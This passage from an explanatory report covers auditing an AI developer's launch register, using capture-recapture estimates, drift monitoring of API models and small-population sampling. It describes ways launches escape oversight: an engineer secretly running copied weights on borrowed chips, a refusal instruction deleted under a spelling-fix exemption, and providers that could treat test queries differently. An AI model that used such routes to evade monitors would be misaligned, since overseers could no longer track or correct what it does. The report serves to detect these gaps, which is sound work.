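(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) / ((m + 1)² (m + 2)) = 41 × 31 × 16 × 6 / (25² × 26) ≈ 7.5.

The square root, about 2.7, is the standard error, which measures how far the estimate would typically differ from the true total through chance alone. Two standard errors either side of the estimate gives a range from 44 to 55. The total can't be as low as 44, since the auditor has already found 46 events. Schwarz advises against this simple range because the errors are lopsided, with a long tail of high estimates.

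He also warns that such ranges leave out any error caused by false assumptions. This is a serious limitation for launches because nobody drew either list at random, so treating a launch's appearance on a list as chance is itself an assumption.

### A closed period and correct matches

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies capture-recapture to deaths in the Gaza conflict, sets out four assumptions behind the two-list method: the population stays the same, matching has no errors, the lists are independent, and every member has the same nonzero chance of being listed. The auditor has some control over the first two.

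For launches, a closed population means that both lists cover the same period and the same kinds of event. If the auditor forgot to remove three January launches from the second list, they would look like events missing from the register, and the estimate would rise from 49.8 to 54.8. A register entry for a model that the company never launched would also raise the estimate, because nothing on the second list could match it. The auditor checked for this and confirmed that all 16 events found only in the register took place.

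Matching errors can move the estimate in either direction. Without the two matches the auditor made by hand, m would have been 22 and the estimate 54.3. Two false matches would have lowered the estimate to 46.1, making it seem that almost nothing was missing. With numbers this small, the auditor should recheck every doubtful match before trusting the estimate.

### Lists that depend on each other

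Two lists are independent if an event's presence on one doesn't change its chance of being on the other. *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) distinguishes dependence caused by information passing between the lists from dependence caused by the nature of the events, and both kinds can occur with launches.

Communication is the easier kind to prevent. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) discusses people who end up on two agencies' lists because one agency referred them to the other. The paper calls these people "precaptured" and argues that, because of the referral, they provide no information about the size of the population.

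The auditor avoided this mistake by leaving the 16 register-only events off the second list. Adding them would have brought the second list to 46 events, 40 of them matching the register. Chapman's formula would then have given a total of exactly 46, with a standard error of zero. This would have seemed to prove that no events were missing, but only because the register's entries had been copied onto the second list.

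Differences between events are harder to deal with. A major public release gets a review, new server settings, a billable name and wide attention within the company, while a small change for one internal team may leave few traces. Events in the register are therefore more likely than others to be on the second list too, which statisticians call positive dependence. This makes the estimate of missed events too low, because the lists overlap more than they would by chance.

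Of the events on the second list, 24 are in the register and 6 are not, so the odds of being in the register are 4 to 1. The basic formula assumes the same odds for events not on the second list. The register has 16 of those, so the formula estimates that both lists missed 4, for a total of 50. Suppose instead that the odds of being in the register are three times as high for events on the second list as for other events. The odds for the others are then 4 to 3, so both lists would have missed an estimated 12 events. The total would be 58, and the basic formula's estimate would be 8 too low.

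| How many times higher the odds are | Events on neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent lists) | 4 | 50 |
| 2 | 8 | 54 |
| 3 | 12 | 58 |
| 5 | 20 | 66 |
| 10 | 40 | 86 |

Every row fits the auditor's figures of 40, 30 and 24 equally well, so the lists cannot show which row is right. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of Norwegian registers, quotes earlier researchers as saying that neither independence nor equal chances of being listed "can be directly tested". In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021), a small amount of positive dependence made little difference to the estimates, but a larger amount mattered.

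Statisticians have proposed reporting a range instead of a single figure. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) assumes only that the dependence between the lists lies within certain bounds, and calculates a range that covers all of those possibilities. An auditor who thinks the odds of being on one list are at most three times higher for events on the other could report 50 to 58 events, before allowing for chance. But the auditor still has to guess the bound, because there are no past studies of AI launches to base it on.

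Another remedy is a third list. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because a third is needed to check whether two depend on each other. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* used three sources to estimate breast cancer cases. One pair of sources gave an estimate of 958 cases, while the other two pairs gave 814 and 766. A test against the third source suggested that cases on one list in the first pair were less likely to be on the other. This negative dependence makes an estimate too high. After the researchers merged those two sources, they estimated about 803 cases.

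More lists don't always show how many events were missed, however. Jones and colleagues examined three English lists of people with serious drug problems, taken from treatment, arrest and probation records. Four statistical models fitted the counts perfectly but gave totals ranging from 288,000 to 927,000. Choosing between them required knowing how the agencies referred people to each other. An AI auditor would similarly learn more from asking how entries get into each list than from fitting another model.

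### Launches that neither list could contain

The last assumption, that all events are equally likely to be listed, can be partly relaxed. Schwarz explains that the estimate is still valid if the chances are equal on just one of the lists, or if they vary on both for unrelated reasons. The estimate is too low if the same events are hard to find on both lists.

One solution is to make separate estimates for groups such as public releases and internal deployments, and add them up. The invented developer has only 24 matches, so the auditor could form at most three groups with more than 7 matches each, and three only if the matches divided evenly.

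Grouping also can't help with events that have no chance of appearing on either list. Suppose an engineer copied an unreleased model's weights in an earlier year. To keep the project secret, the engineer tells nobody and runs the model this year from a private script, on chips booked for another job. The deployment never enters the register. It is also missing from the other list, because the year's configuration history, access grants and weight logs contain no trace of the model and the extra computing is too light to stand out.

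This is the worst case for the method. Whether the developer had ten such deployments or a hundred, the auditor would still have 40 events in the register, 30 on the second list and 24 on both, and would still estimate 49.8. Schwarz says the estimate always excludes members of the population that cannot be caught. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* gives a similar caution about its own figures, which cover what its sampling process has not yet drawn but not "what no sampling process could ever find".

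The March deployment might have been missing from the estimate as well as from the register if the engineers had run the model from a private script instead of the code-writing tool.

### Whether to keep searching

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam note in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that software development doesn't fully meet the assumptions of capture-recapture, so the method underestimates the number of remaining faults. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* tested the method on real requirements documents and found that its estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but judged them useful for deciding whether to inspect a document again.

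An auditor of launches can use the estimate in the same way. If it is well above the number of events found, and the auditor has ruled out missed matches and surplus entries, the auditor has reason to keep searching. Dependent lists or secret launches could also produce an estimate close to the number found, so a close estimate doesn't justify stopping, and the auditor should never present the estimate as proof that the list is complete.

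At the invented developer, the estimate is that about 4 events are missing from both lists, and positive dependence between the lists probably makes this too low. The auditor decides to search further. The estimate doesn't show where to look, so the auditor returns to the serving configuration history, the richest record, and rereads the rows set aside earlier as exempt or outside the rule.

Two of them are launch events missing from the register. In the first, an employee filed an edit to a system prompt under the exemption for spelling corrections, but the edit also deleted an instruction to refuse certain requests. In the second, engineers moved a model to new chips, which the rule doesn't count as a launch event, but the same change also gave the model a web browsing tool.

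If the auditor adds these 2 events to the second list, the estimate of events still missing rises from about 4 to about 5, rather than falling to 2. With n2 now 32 and m still 24, Chapman's formula gives a total of 53.1 events. The estimate rises because the register now lacks 8 of the 32 events on the second list, instead of 6 of 30.

The auditor rereads all the excluded rows and rechecks the other available records but finds nothing new. The auditor then stops because there is nowhere promising left to search, even though the estimate alone would justify continuing. The final list has 48 events, 8 of which were not in the register.

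## Detecting undisclosed model changes from outside

The invented developer's auditor compiled the list of 48 events from the company's internal records. For models sold to the public, the answers customers receive are another source. Drift monitoring means repeatedly sending a model the same requests and testing whether its answers have changed. It can reveal an unannounced update and roughly when it happened, and it requires only a customer account.

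An unchanged language model can answer the same question in different ways, because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each one at random, with more likely tokens picked more often. A difference between two answers therefore doesn't prove that the model has changed. The monitor has to test whether two batches of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

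### What a model's name reveals

Customers can't always tell from a model's name whether the model has changed. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored nine developers on what they disclose after a launch, using public documents and ordinary access to each developer's API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests. All nine offer versioned names, but only two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently refers to. Eight keep a changelog, but the changelogs cover new models and prices better than changes to existing models, and only two developers flag changes that matter for safety. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to check that the model answering a request is the one tested in the published safety evaluation.

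One DeepSeek alias, "deepseek-chat", covered ten releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek disclosed them in its release notes, but a customer who looked only at the name would have missed all of them. Providers can identify versions more precisely. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash of its contents, which an evaluator can record and check later.

### Repeating a benchmark

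The simplest way to look for a change is to run the same test on a model at two different times. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. On one task, deciding whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent.

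GPT-4's drop in accuracy at identifying prime numbers looks worse than it was. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version called almost every number composite, so it got about half of them right. It had also stopped working through the problem step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. OpenAI had publicly labeled both versions with dates, so the study showed how much two versions of a model can differ but did not show that OpenAI had secretly changed either one.

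*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports a later comparison that comes closer to showing a silent update. It tested GPT-5 through the API in early October 2025 and compared the results with another benchmark team's from mid-August. The model showed about ten times as many harmful behaviors as helpful ones in August, and roughly the reverse in October. The older GPT-4o scored about the same both times, which suggests that the difference did not come from the test. But Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that the provider can reassign the model name used in this comparison to updated versions. The change may have been a routine reassignment of that name.

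Benchmarks are also expensive to repeat. Chauvin and colleagues mention a project called DailyBench that tested five models four times a day. It ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Comparing the wording of answers

A benchmark reduces each answer to right or wrong, which discards most of the information in the text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the wording itself. Their test works as follows:

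1. Choose a set of prompts, such as 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue.
2. Collect two batches of answers, with about 10 answers to each prompt in each batch. One batch comes from the API and the other from a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the model or the same API at an earlier date.
3. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token. This count is the pair's similarity.
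4. Calculate D = (average similarity within batch 1) + (average similarity within batch 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches).
5. Mix the batches, divide the answers at random into two new ones, and calculate D again. Repeat this many times.

If both batches come from the same model, answers are as similar across the batches as within them, so D is close to zero. If the real D is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a D at least as large as the real one. This procedure is a permutation test, and D is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy.

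In simulations with five open models, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting an altered version, with a false alarm rate of 5 percent. The alterations were quantization and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test was much less likely to detect a mild reduction in precision, from 32 to 16 bits.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers then tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves one model) run by nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models. Meta had published the models' weights, which gave the researchers a trusted reference. Eleven of the 31 endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. Each test cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses the connection and says that the company did not see the results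 before publication.

These results show that some hosts served something other than the plain published model, but they don't show when any host changed its model. For a closed model, outsiders have no reference copy, so they must compare the model's answers with its own earlier ones. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three resellers of well-known models and cautions that a pass does not certify that a reseller is serving the right model, since it covers only the samples tested.

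Other features of the text can also reveal a model change. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) scores thousands of generated reviews and news items for qualities such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary, then tests whether the distribution of scores has shifted.

### Tracking log-probabilities

Comparing texts takes many answers because each answer shows only the tokens the model picked. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, as logarithms. In Chauvin and colleagues' method, the monitor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records these log-probabilities.

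The numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, because servers process many customers' requests together and successive requests may go to different chips. The monitor therefore collects several replies from each of two periods and averages the log-probability of each token in each period. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the monitor fills the gap with the lowest value in that reply. The test statistic S is the average absolute difference between the two periods:

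S = (1/n) × Σ |a₁ᵢ − a₂ᵢ|,

where n is the number of different tokens observed and a₁ᵢ and a₂ᵢ are token i's averages in the first and second periods.

Suppose the replies contain three tokens, with averages of −0.4, −1.6 and −3.0 in the first period and −0.5, −1.3 and −3.2 in the second. The differences are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, so S is 0.2. The monitor then shuffles the replies between the periods, as in the previous method. If only 8 of 1,000 shuffles give an S of 0.2 or more, the p-value is 0.008, and the monitor can conclude that something changed.

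To measure how small a change the method can detect, the researchers built the TinyChange benchmark. It contains 58 altered versions of each of five open models, 290 in total, made by fine-tuning the model, removing some of its weights or adding random noise to them. A method's score is the probability that it ranks a comparison of the original with an altered version above a comparison of the original with itself, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1.

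| Method | TinyChange score | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions from a standard benchmark | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. The margins of error for the first two scores overlap, so the method's clearest advantage over a benchmark is its lower cost. The models were small, with at most 8 billion weights, and the method's developers also designed the benchmark.

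### Thirty-seven suspected changes

The method is cheap enough that the researchers could query 189 real endpoints from 10 providers every hour. They did this for more than four months, though they monitored some endpoints for less time.

They used a stricter rule than in the laboratory test. Each hour, they compared the latest 24 replies with the previous 24 and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. A light round of fine-tuning would probably not raise S that much, so the sensitivity measured on TinyChange doesn't apply to these results.

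The rule flagged 37 changes on 29 endpoints. In the table, an endpoint-year is one endpoint watched for one year.

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Changes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
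| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Hosting companies accounted for 36 of the 37 changes. Of the 37, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A service running one of these models can still change because the host chooses the precision, system prompt and server software. The other three changes affected closed models, including Grok 4 at xAI and GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure.

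The total may overstate the number of separate changes. Two of the flagged changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model. Another, at Chutes, was probably a superficial change in how the service turned the model's output into text, since the probabilities stayed the same.

In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some providers about the changes flagged up to that point. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. None of the four confirmed or denied a particular change.

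The zero for OpenAI is easy to overread. Suppose changes to an endpoint happen independently at a constant rate of r per year, and the monitor detects all of them. The chance of seeing none in 6.9 endpoint-years is then e^(−6.9r). The highest rate that would still leave a 5 percent chance of seeing none is

r = −ln(0.05) / 6.9 ≈ 3.0 / 6.9 ≈ 0.43 changes per endpoint per year.

Finding no changes at OpenAI is therefore compatible with each endpoint changing as often as every 28 months or so, or about 0.43 times a year. xAI's rate was lower than that, at about 0.36 (one change in 2.8 endpoint-years), so the data don't show that OpenAI's endpoints were more stable than xAI's. They do suggest that OpenAI's were more stable than those of the busier hosting companies. If OpenAI's endpoints had changed at Fireworks' rate of 2.2 times a year, the monitor would have flagged about 15 changes.

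Both assumptions are doubtful. An upgrade to OpenAI's servers might affect all 19 endpoints on the same day. If every change did so, the 6.9 endpoint-years could amount to little more than four months of separate observation, and the bound would rise to about 8 changes a year. Changes too small to trigger the alert rule would also not appear in the count.

By contrast, a small experiment suggests that one of OpenAI's dated snapshots changed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a GPT-4o snapshot from August 2024 as an evaluator in eight runs in May 2026 and eight in June. The measured effect averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. The researchers checked that the procedure and model name were the same, and they consider a silent update the only plausible explanation. However, OpenAI has not confirmed an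 update, and a fault in the test software could also produce eight identical zeros.

### Inputs on the border

Log-probability tracking works only where the API returns log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many providers' models, the researchers found that just 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking) that needs only the output tokens. It uses inputs for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the response.

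The method depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of token is. If the scores of the two leading tokens differ by d and the temperature is T, the model picks the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)),

ignoring all other tokens. In an exact tie, d is zero and the probability is one half at any temperature. Now suppose that an update raises the first token's score by 0.01. At temperature 1, its probability rises to 0.5025, and noticing the difference would take more than 100,000 queries. At temperature 0.001, its probability rises to 0.99995, and a handful of queries is enough. If the first token had been well ahead already, it would have won every time before and after the update, and low-temperature queries would reveal nothing.

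In theory, exact ties should almost never happen. In practice, rounding and fluctuations in the servers' arithmetic make many close contests behave like ties.

B3IT has two stages. In the first, the monitor sends many short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer, called border inputs. It then samples five of them 50 times each to record how often each token appears. In the second stage, it sends each of the five inputs three more times and compares the results with the record. If an input used to give "yes" and "no" equally often and now gives only "yes", the share of "yes" has risen from 0.5 to 1, which is a distance of 0.5.

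An unchanged model could give the same token three times in a row by luck. If an input is evenly split between two tokens, the chance is 1 in 4. The chance that this happens on all five inputs is about 1 in 1,000, so the method averages the distance over several inputs.

On TinyChange, extended to nine models, B3IT scored 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, the next-best method that relies on tokens alone, scored 0.61 at that cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

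The researchers then queried 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They flagged a change if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. Together AI's changelog corroborates one of these changes, since it shows that on January 29 the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model twice the size. Two others, at different hosts, involved a DeepSeek model that Together AI had redirected to a newer version on January 23, so those hosts may have made a similar swap. Nobody has explained the remaining five. The three changes with a possible explanation all involve open-weight models at hosting companies, as do most of the changes found through log-probabilities.

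### Two recent additions

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model simple questions with a fixed set of answers, such as picking a random number or color. A model consistently gives some answers more often than others, so the share of each answer works as a fingerprint. With five questions and 250 requests, the test distinguished most pairs among 16 models for less than five cents.

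The method is meant to catch resellers who substitute cheaper models, but an auditor could store a model's fingerprint in January and compare it with later ones. The method can also estimate what share of requests a reseller sends to a substitute. So far the researchers have shown this only in simulations, and it requires fingerprints of the possible substitutes. For some models, the test also reported a difference when only the settings had changed slightly.

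All these tests detect any kind of change, but an auditor of launch reviews mainly wants to know whether the model now behaves less safely. Kaplan measures this directly, with questions on whether a model seeks extra resources, accepts human oversight and refuses harmful requests. The procedure first compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. It can detect shifts of a few percentage points, and when it detects no change, it reports how large a change it could have missed.

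Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. One of the models, which reasons before it answers, gave normal-looking answers even when three-quarters of the training data was harmful, and the damage showed only at 90 percent. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An auditor who follows up an alert should therefore test the model with reasoning on and off. The auditor also needs baseline results from before the change, which outsiders can't collect once the developer has replaced the snapshot.

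### Changed answers without a launch

A change in answers doesn't have to come from a new model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the company's servers that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year:

- From August 5, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a feature that accepts much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8 percent of requests. After a routine change in load balancing on August 29, the share rose, reaching 16 percent in the worst hour on August 31.
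- From August 25, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made unlikely tokens likely. A few users who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answers.
- A change to the code that selects tokens, deployed around the same time, exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates the code for the chips. As a result, the model sometimes dropped the likeliest token.

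Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4 and withdrew the other two changes between September 2 and 12. It says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

Anthropic took weeks to find the causes, even with full access to its own systems. Its benchmarks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so users' complaints seemed contradictory.

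If a monitor had detected these faults, an auditor would have been wrong to take the alert for an unreviewed launch, even though the answers had changed. Under the invented developer's rule, the wrong setting and the compiler bug count as changes to server software, so they fall outside the population. The routing error would belong on the list if the servers for long inputs ran a configuration that nobody had reviewed for ordinary users, because the error exposed those users to it.

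### What monitoring misses

Neither log-probability tracking nor B3IT can distinguish new model weights from new chips or software. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test has the same limit. Outsiders also have no list of actual changes to check the alerts against, so nobody can say how many of the 37 flagged changes were false alarms or how many real changes the monitor missed.

Partial rollouts are especially hard to detect. In August the invented developer tried a new version on 1 percent of its traffic for a week. About one in a hundred replies to a monitor tracking log-probabilities would have come from the new version, so the averages would have moved by about a hundredth of the difference between the two versions. S would have risen above 1.0 only if the versions differed by more than 100 on the logarithmic scale, which is implausibly large. B3IT's live rule would also have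 required at least four days of clearly changed answers.

Anthropic's routing error is a real example of this problem. When it was affecting 0.8 percent of requests, a monitor sending 24 requests a day would have had about an 18 percent chance each day of reaching a wrong server at least once. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user's follow-up requests tended to go to the same server. Some customers were badly affected while others, perhaps including the monitor, saw no effect.

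Some interfaces restrict the queries a monitor can send or the output it can see. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which makes one-token queries impossible there. For two models on Amazon's service, the B3IT researchers could not see the first token because the API hid the model's reasoning. Chatbots are even harder to monitor. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven developers with both an API and a chatbot disclose which snapshot the chatbot uses.

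A monitor can detect only some kinds of launch event. New weights and a rewritten system prompt usually affect even the first token. A test that sends only the letter "x" would probably not detect a loosened filter on finished answers, because such a filter does not affect the first token. Opening a model to a new kind of customer does not change its answers. A monitor cannot detect internal deployments because outsiders cannot query them. A provider could also recognize test queries and treat them differently from ordinary ones.

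Finally, monitoring may breach the provider's terms. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study either explicitly restrict benchmarking or ban competitive uses in language broad enough to cover it. An auditor hired by the developer can ask for written permission, but an independent researcher may have to risk losing access.

### From an alert to the register

An alert gives the auditor a date to ask the developer about. Before asking, the auditor saves the raw replies with their times, notes the exact model name in the requests, and sends a fresh batch to check that the difference persists. The date should be a range, from the last batch that looked normal to the first that did not. This range may be less than a day with hourly queries but is wider with one query a day, and at that rate a rule like B3IT's confirms the change only four days later.

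The auditor then looks for a register entry or an exemption for that model within the range, using the same matching rules as in the reconciliation. If there is neither, the serving configuration history should show what changed. Public incident reports can also help, but they may be posted long after a fault begins. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on the company's status page, has entries for September 12 and 17, more than five weeks after the first fault began. An auditor who searched by posting date would not have connected them with an alert from early August.

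Next the auditor asks the team responsible to explain the alert and provide supporting documents. For example, if the team says it only upgraded the server software, the prompts, filters, tools and hash of the weights should be the same before and after. If the team cannot produce records showing this, the auditor can't rule out a launch and should report the alert as unexplained. An alert alone is not enough to add an event to the population, because it doesn't show what changed.

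An auditor can also check the developer's records against the monitor's flags to measure how many changes the monitor misses. If the records contain ten changes of weights on monitored endpoints and the monitor flagged seven of them, it missed three. The auditor can use this miss rate to judge how weak a month without flags is as evidence that the developer changed nothing. Outsiders can't calculate the rate because they don't have the records.

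Suppose a researcher had monitored all of the invented developer's public endpoints for the year and raised three alerts. The first falls on the day the alias "assistant-latest" moved to the July snapshot, an event already on the list. The second coincides with the move to new chips that also gave a model a web browsing tool. With that alert, the auditor would have found the event sooner than through the second reading of the configuration history. The third is an upgrade of the server software that left the weights, prompts, filters and tools unchanged, so it falls outside the rule. The list stays at 48 events. The researcher would have had no alert for the version that got 1 percent of traffic in August or for the internal deployment in March.

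## Why statistical sampling says little about a few unlike launches

With the list settled at 48 events, the invented developer's auditor can turn to the reviews. The auditor has to look into all 8 events missing from the register anyway, but must still decide how many review files to read for the 40 registered launches. In an ordinary audit, the auditor would use attribute sampling to decide, testing a random sample for deviations to bound the deviation rate in the population.

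### How attribute sampling works

Before drawing the sample, the auditor chooses a tolerable deviation rate and an acceptable risk of being wrong. The most important risk is that the sample looks good even though the control works badly. According to the PCAOB, auditors who quantify this risk might allow 5 to 10 percent.

Suppose that a share p of a very large population deviates. The chance that one randomly chosen item is in order is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all in order is (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants this chance to be no greater than the acceptable risk if p is as high as the tolerable rate:

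(1 − p)^n ≤ risk.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the sample size:

n ≥ ln(risk) / ln(1 − p).

For a risk of 5 percent and a tolerable deviation rate of 5 percent, the sample size is ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 items. The AICPA's guide gives the same figure, and the PCAOB uses a sample of 60 in its example. If all 59 items are in order, the auditor can claim 95 percent confidence that the deviation rate is below 5 percent. The 95 percent describes the method, in that at least 95 percent of such samples would contain a deviation if the true rate were 5 percent or more.

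The result changes quickly if the sample does contain one. With d deviations among n items, the upper limit on the deviation rate is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) = risk, summed over k from 0 to d,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a sample of 60, the AICPA's table puts the limit at 4.9 percent with no deviations, 7.7 percent with one and 10.2 percent with two. An auditor who wants to allow for one deviation and still stay under 5 percent has to start with 93 items.

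The invented developer has only 40 registered launches, fewer than the 59 that the formula requires. Accepting a risk of 10 percent lowers the required sample to 45, which is still more launches than the developer has. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) also sets 45 as the minimum sample size for testing controls.

### The calculation for 40 files

The formula breaks down because it assumes that the population is too large for the sample to use up. With 40 files, every file the auditor reads leaves one fewer in which a deviation could be hiding. The hypergeometric distribution takes this into account. If D of N events are deviations, the chance that a random sample of n misses all of them is

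C(N − D, n) / C(N, n).

With 2 deviations among 40 events, the chance that a random sample of n files misses both is (40 − n)(39 − n) / (40 × 39). That chance is 5.8 percent for 30 files and 4.6 percent for 31, so the auditor needs to read 31 files for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one deviation. With a single deviation, the chance of missing it is (40 − n) / 40, so the auditor needs to read 38 files to reduce it to 5 percent.

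| Deviations among the 40 | Chance that a sample of 25 finds at least one | Files needed for a 95 percent chance | Claim the auditor can make if all those files are in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.4% | 25 | No more than 2 deviations |
| 2 | 86.5% | 31 | No more than 1 deviation |
| 1 | 62.5% | 38 | No deviations |

The number of files an auditor needs depends on the wording of the claim, because 2 deviations in 40 are exactly 5 percent. The auditor needs 25 files to say that the rate is "no more than 5 percent" and 31 to say that it is "below 5 percent".

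The small-population formula gives a tighter upper limit on deviations than the usual tables do for the same sample. The AICPA's table, which assumes a large population, gives an upper limit of 11.3 percent for 25 items without a deviation, or four to five launches out of 40. The correct limit is 2 launches. Auditors have long known about this correction, and GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2001) told them to consult a statistician when computing reduced sample sizes for small populations.

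GAO's *Statistical Sampling* applies the same calculation to discovery sampling, a search for rare but intolerable items such as fraud. In its example, evaluators want a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error if 5 of 500 items contain one. They need a sample of 225, whereas the large-population formula would require 299. GAO says that finding an error shows that the error rate is at least the 1 percent they had called intolerable. That claim is too strong, because one error among 500 items proves only a rate of at least 0.2 percent. Finding an error is still a good reason to look further.

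The usual tables don't work here because they give a sample size of 59 and there are only 40 launches, but the auditor can still sample from the 40 and calculate the risk correctly. However, sampling saves only a modest amount of work, and a random sample may leave out the launch that everyone will ask about. A sample of 25 has a 37.5 percent chance of omitting any given flagship model. If the company launched two flagships in the year, the chance of omitting at least one is about 62 percent.

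### Launches that differ in risk and in their review

The AICPA's guide assumes that staff apply a control in the same way to every transaction, whatever its size, so it advises against testing only large payments. If a clerk checks a $50 invoice and a $50,000 invoice by the same steps, either one shows whether the clerk follows the procedure.

A program handles every transaction alike until somebody changes it. AICPA's *Characteristics of Audit Sampling* (2017) therefore allows an auditor to test an automated control just once, or a few times, if the company has good controls over changes to its systems. Acceptance sampling, a method for deciding whether to accept a batch of goods, also depends on uniformity. GAO warns that it assumes a continuous stream of "homogeneous items", such as ball bearings or artillery shells.

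Launch reviews vary widely. Several teams may test a flagship model for weeks, and senior managers may argue over the result, while one reviewer may spend an afternoon on a checklist for a new system prompt. Both appear in the register as reviews, but a well-run checklist is little evidence of whether the managers would have stopped the flagship launch.

The hypergeometric formula counts files with and without deviations, and it is valid for any fixed list from which the auditor draws at random, even if the launches are unlike. But attribute sampling gives every deviation the same weight, so the deviation rate may not measure what the auditor cares about. Suppose that in one year a manager signs the approval for a minor prompt edit a day late, and in the next year the reviewers skip the biological weapons tests on the company's strongest model. If there are 40 launches in each year and nothing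 else goes wrong, the deviation rate is 2.5 percent in both years.

A random sample is also representative only in a narrow sense. According to the AICPA's 2017 text, "representative" means free from selection bias, and a sample generally represents only how often something goes wrong, not the specific nature of the failures. Three late signatures in a sample of 25 files suggest that the other 15 contain one or two deviations as well, but not that those are also late signatures.

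Dividing the launches into groups of similar events (strata) makes each count more meaningful but leaves very few events in each. In a group of 10, even a sample of 9 misses a single deviation 10 percent of the time, so an auditor who wants at least a 95 percent chance of finding it has to read all 10 files.

When the auditor finds a deviation, the responsible team can also excuse it by saying that the launch was a special case, and it will often be right that no other launch was quite like it. An auditor may treat a deviation as an anomaly under the AUASB's rules only in extremely rare circumstances, and only after doing more work to establish with a high degree of certainty that it does not represent the population. The AICPA adds that a failure with an unusual cause may still point to other unusual failures.

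### A review that changes during the year

Within one audit year, a developer may rewrite its policy, lose its most experienced reviewers or double its number of launches. A single deviation rate for the year then averages over reviews done under different conditions. If the hypothetical developer replaced its review procedure on July 1, the full-year rate could look acceptable because the earlier reviews had few deviations, even if the later ones had many.

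Under the AICPA's guide, when one control replaces another during the year, an auditor can draw one sample from the whole year to rely on both, or concentrate on the newer control if the later months are the main concern. For launches, the newer control usually matters more to anyone deciding whether to trust the next release, but an auditor reporting on the whole year has to cover both.

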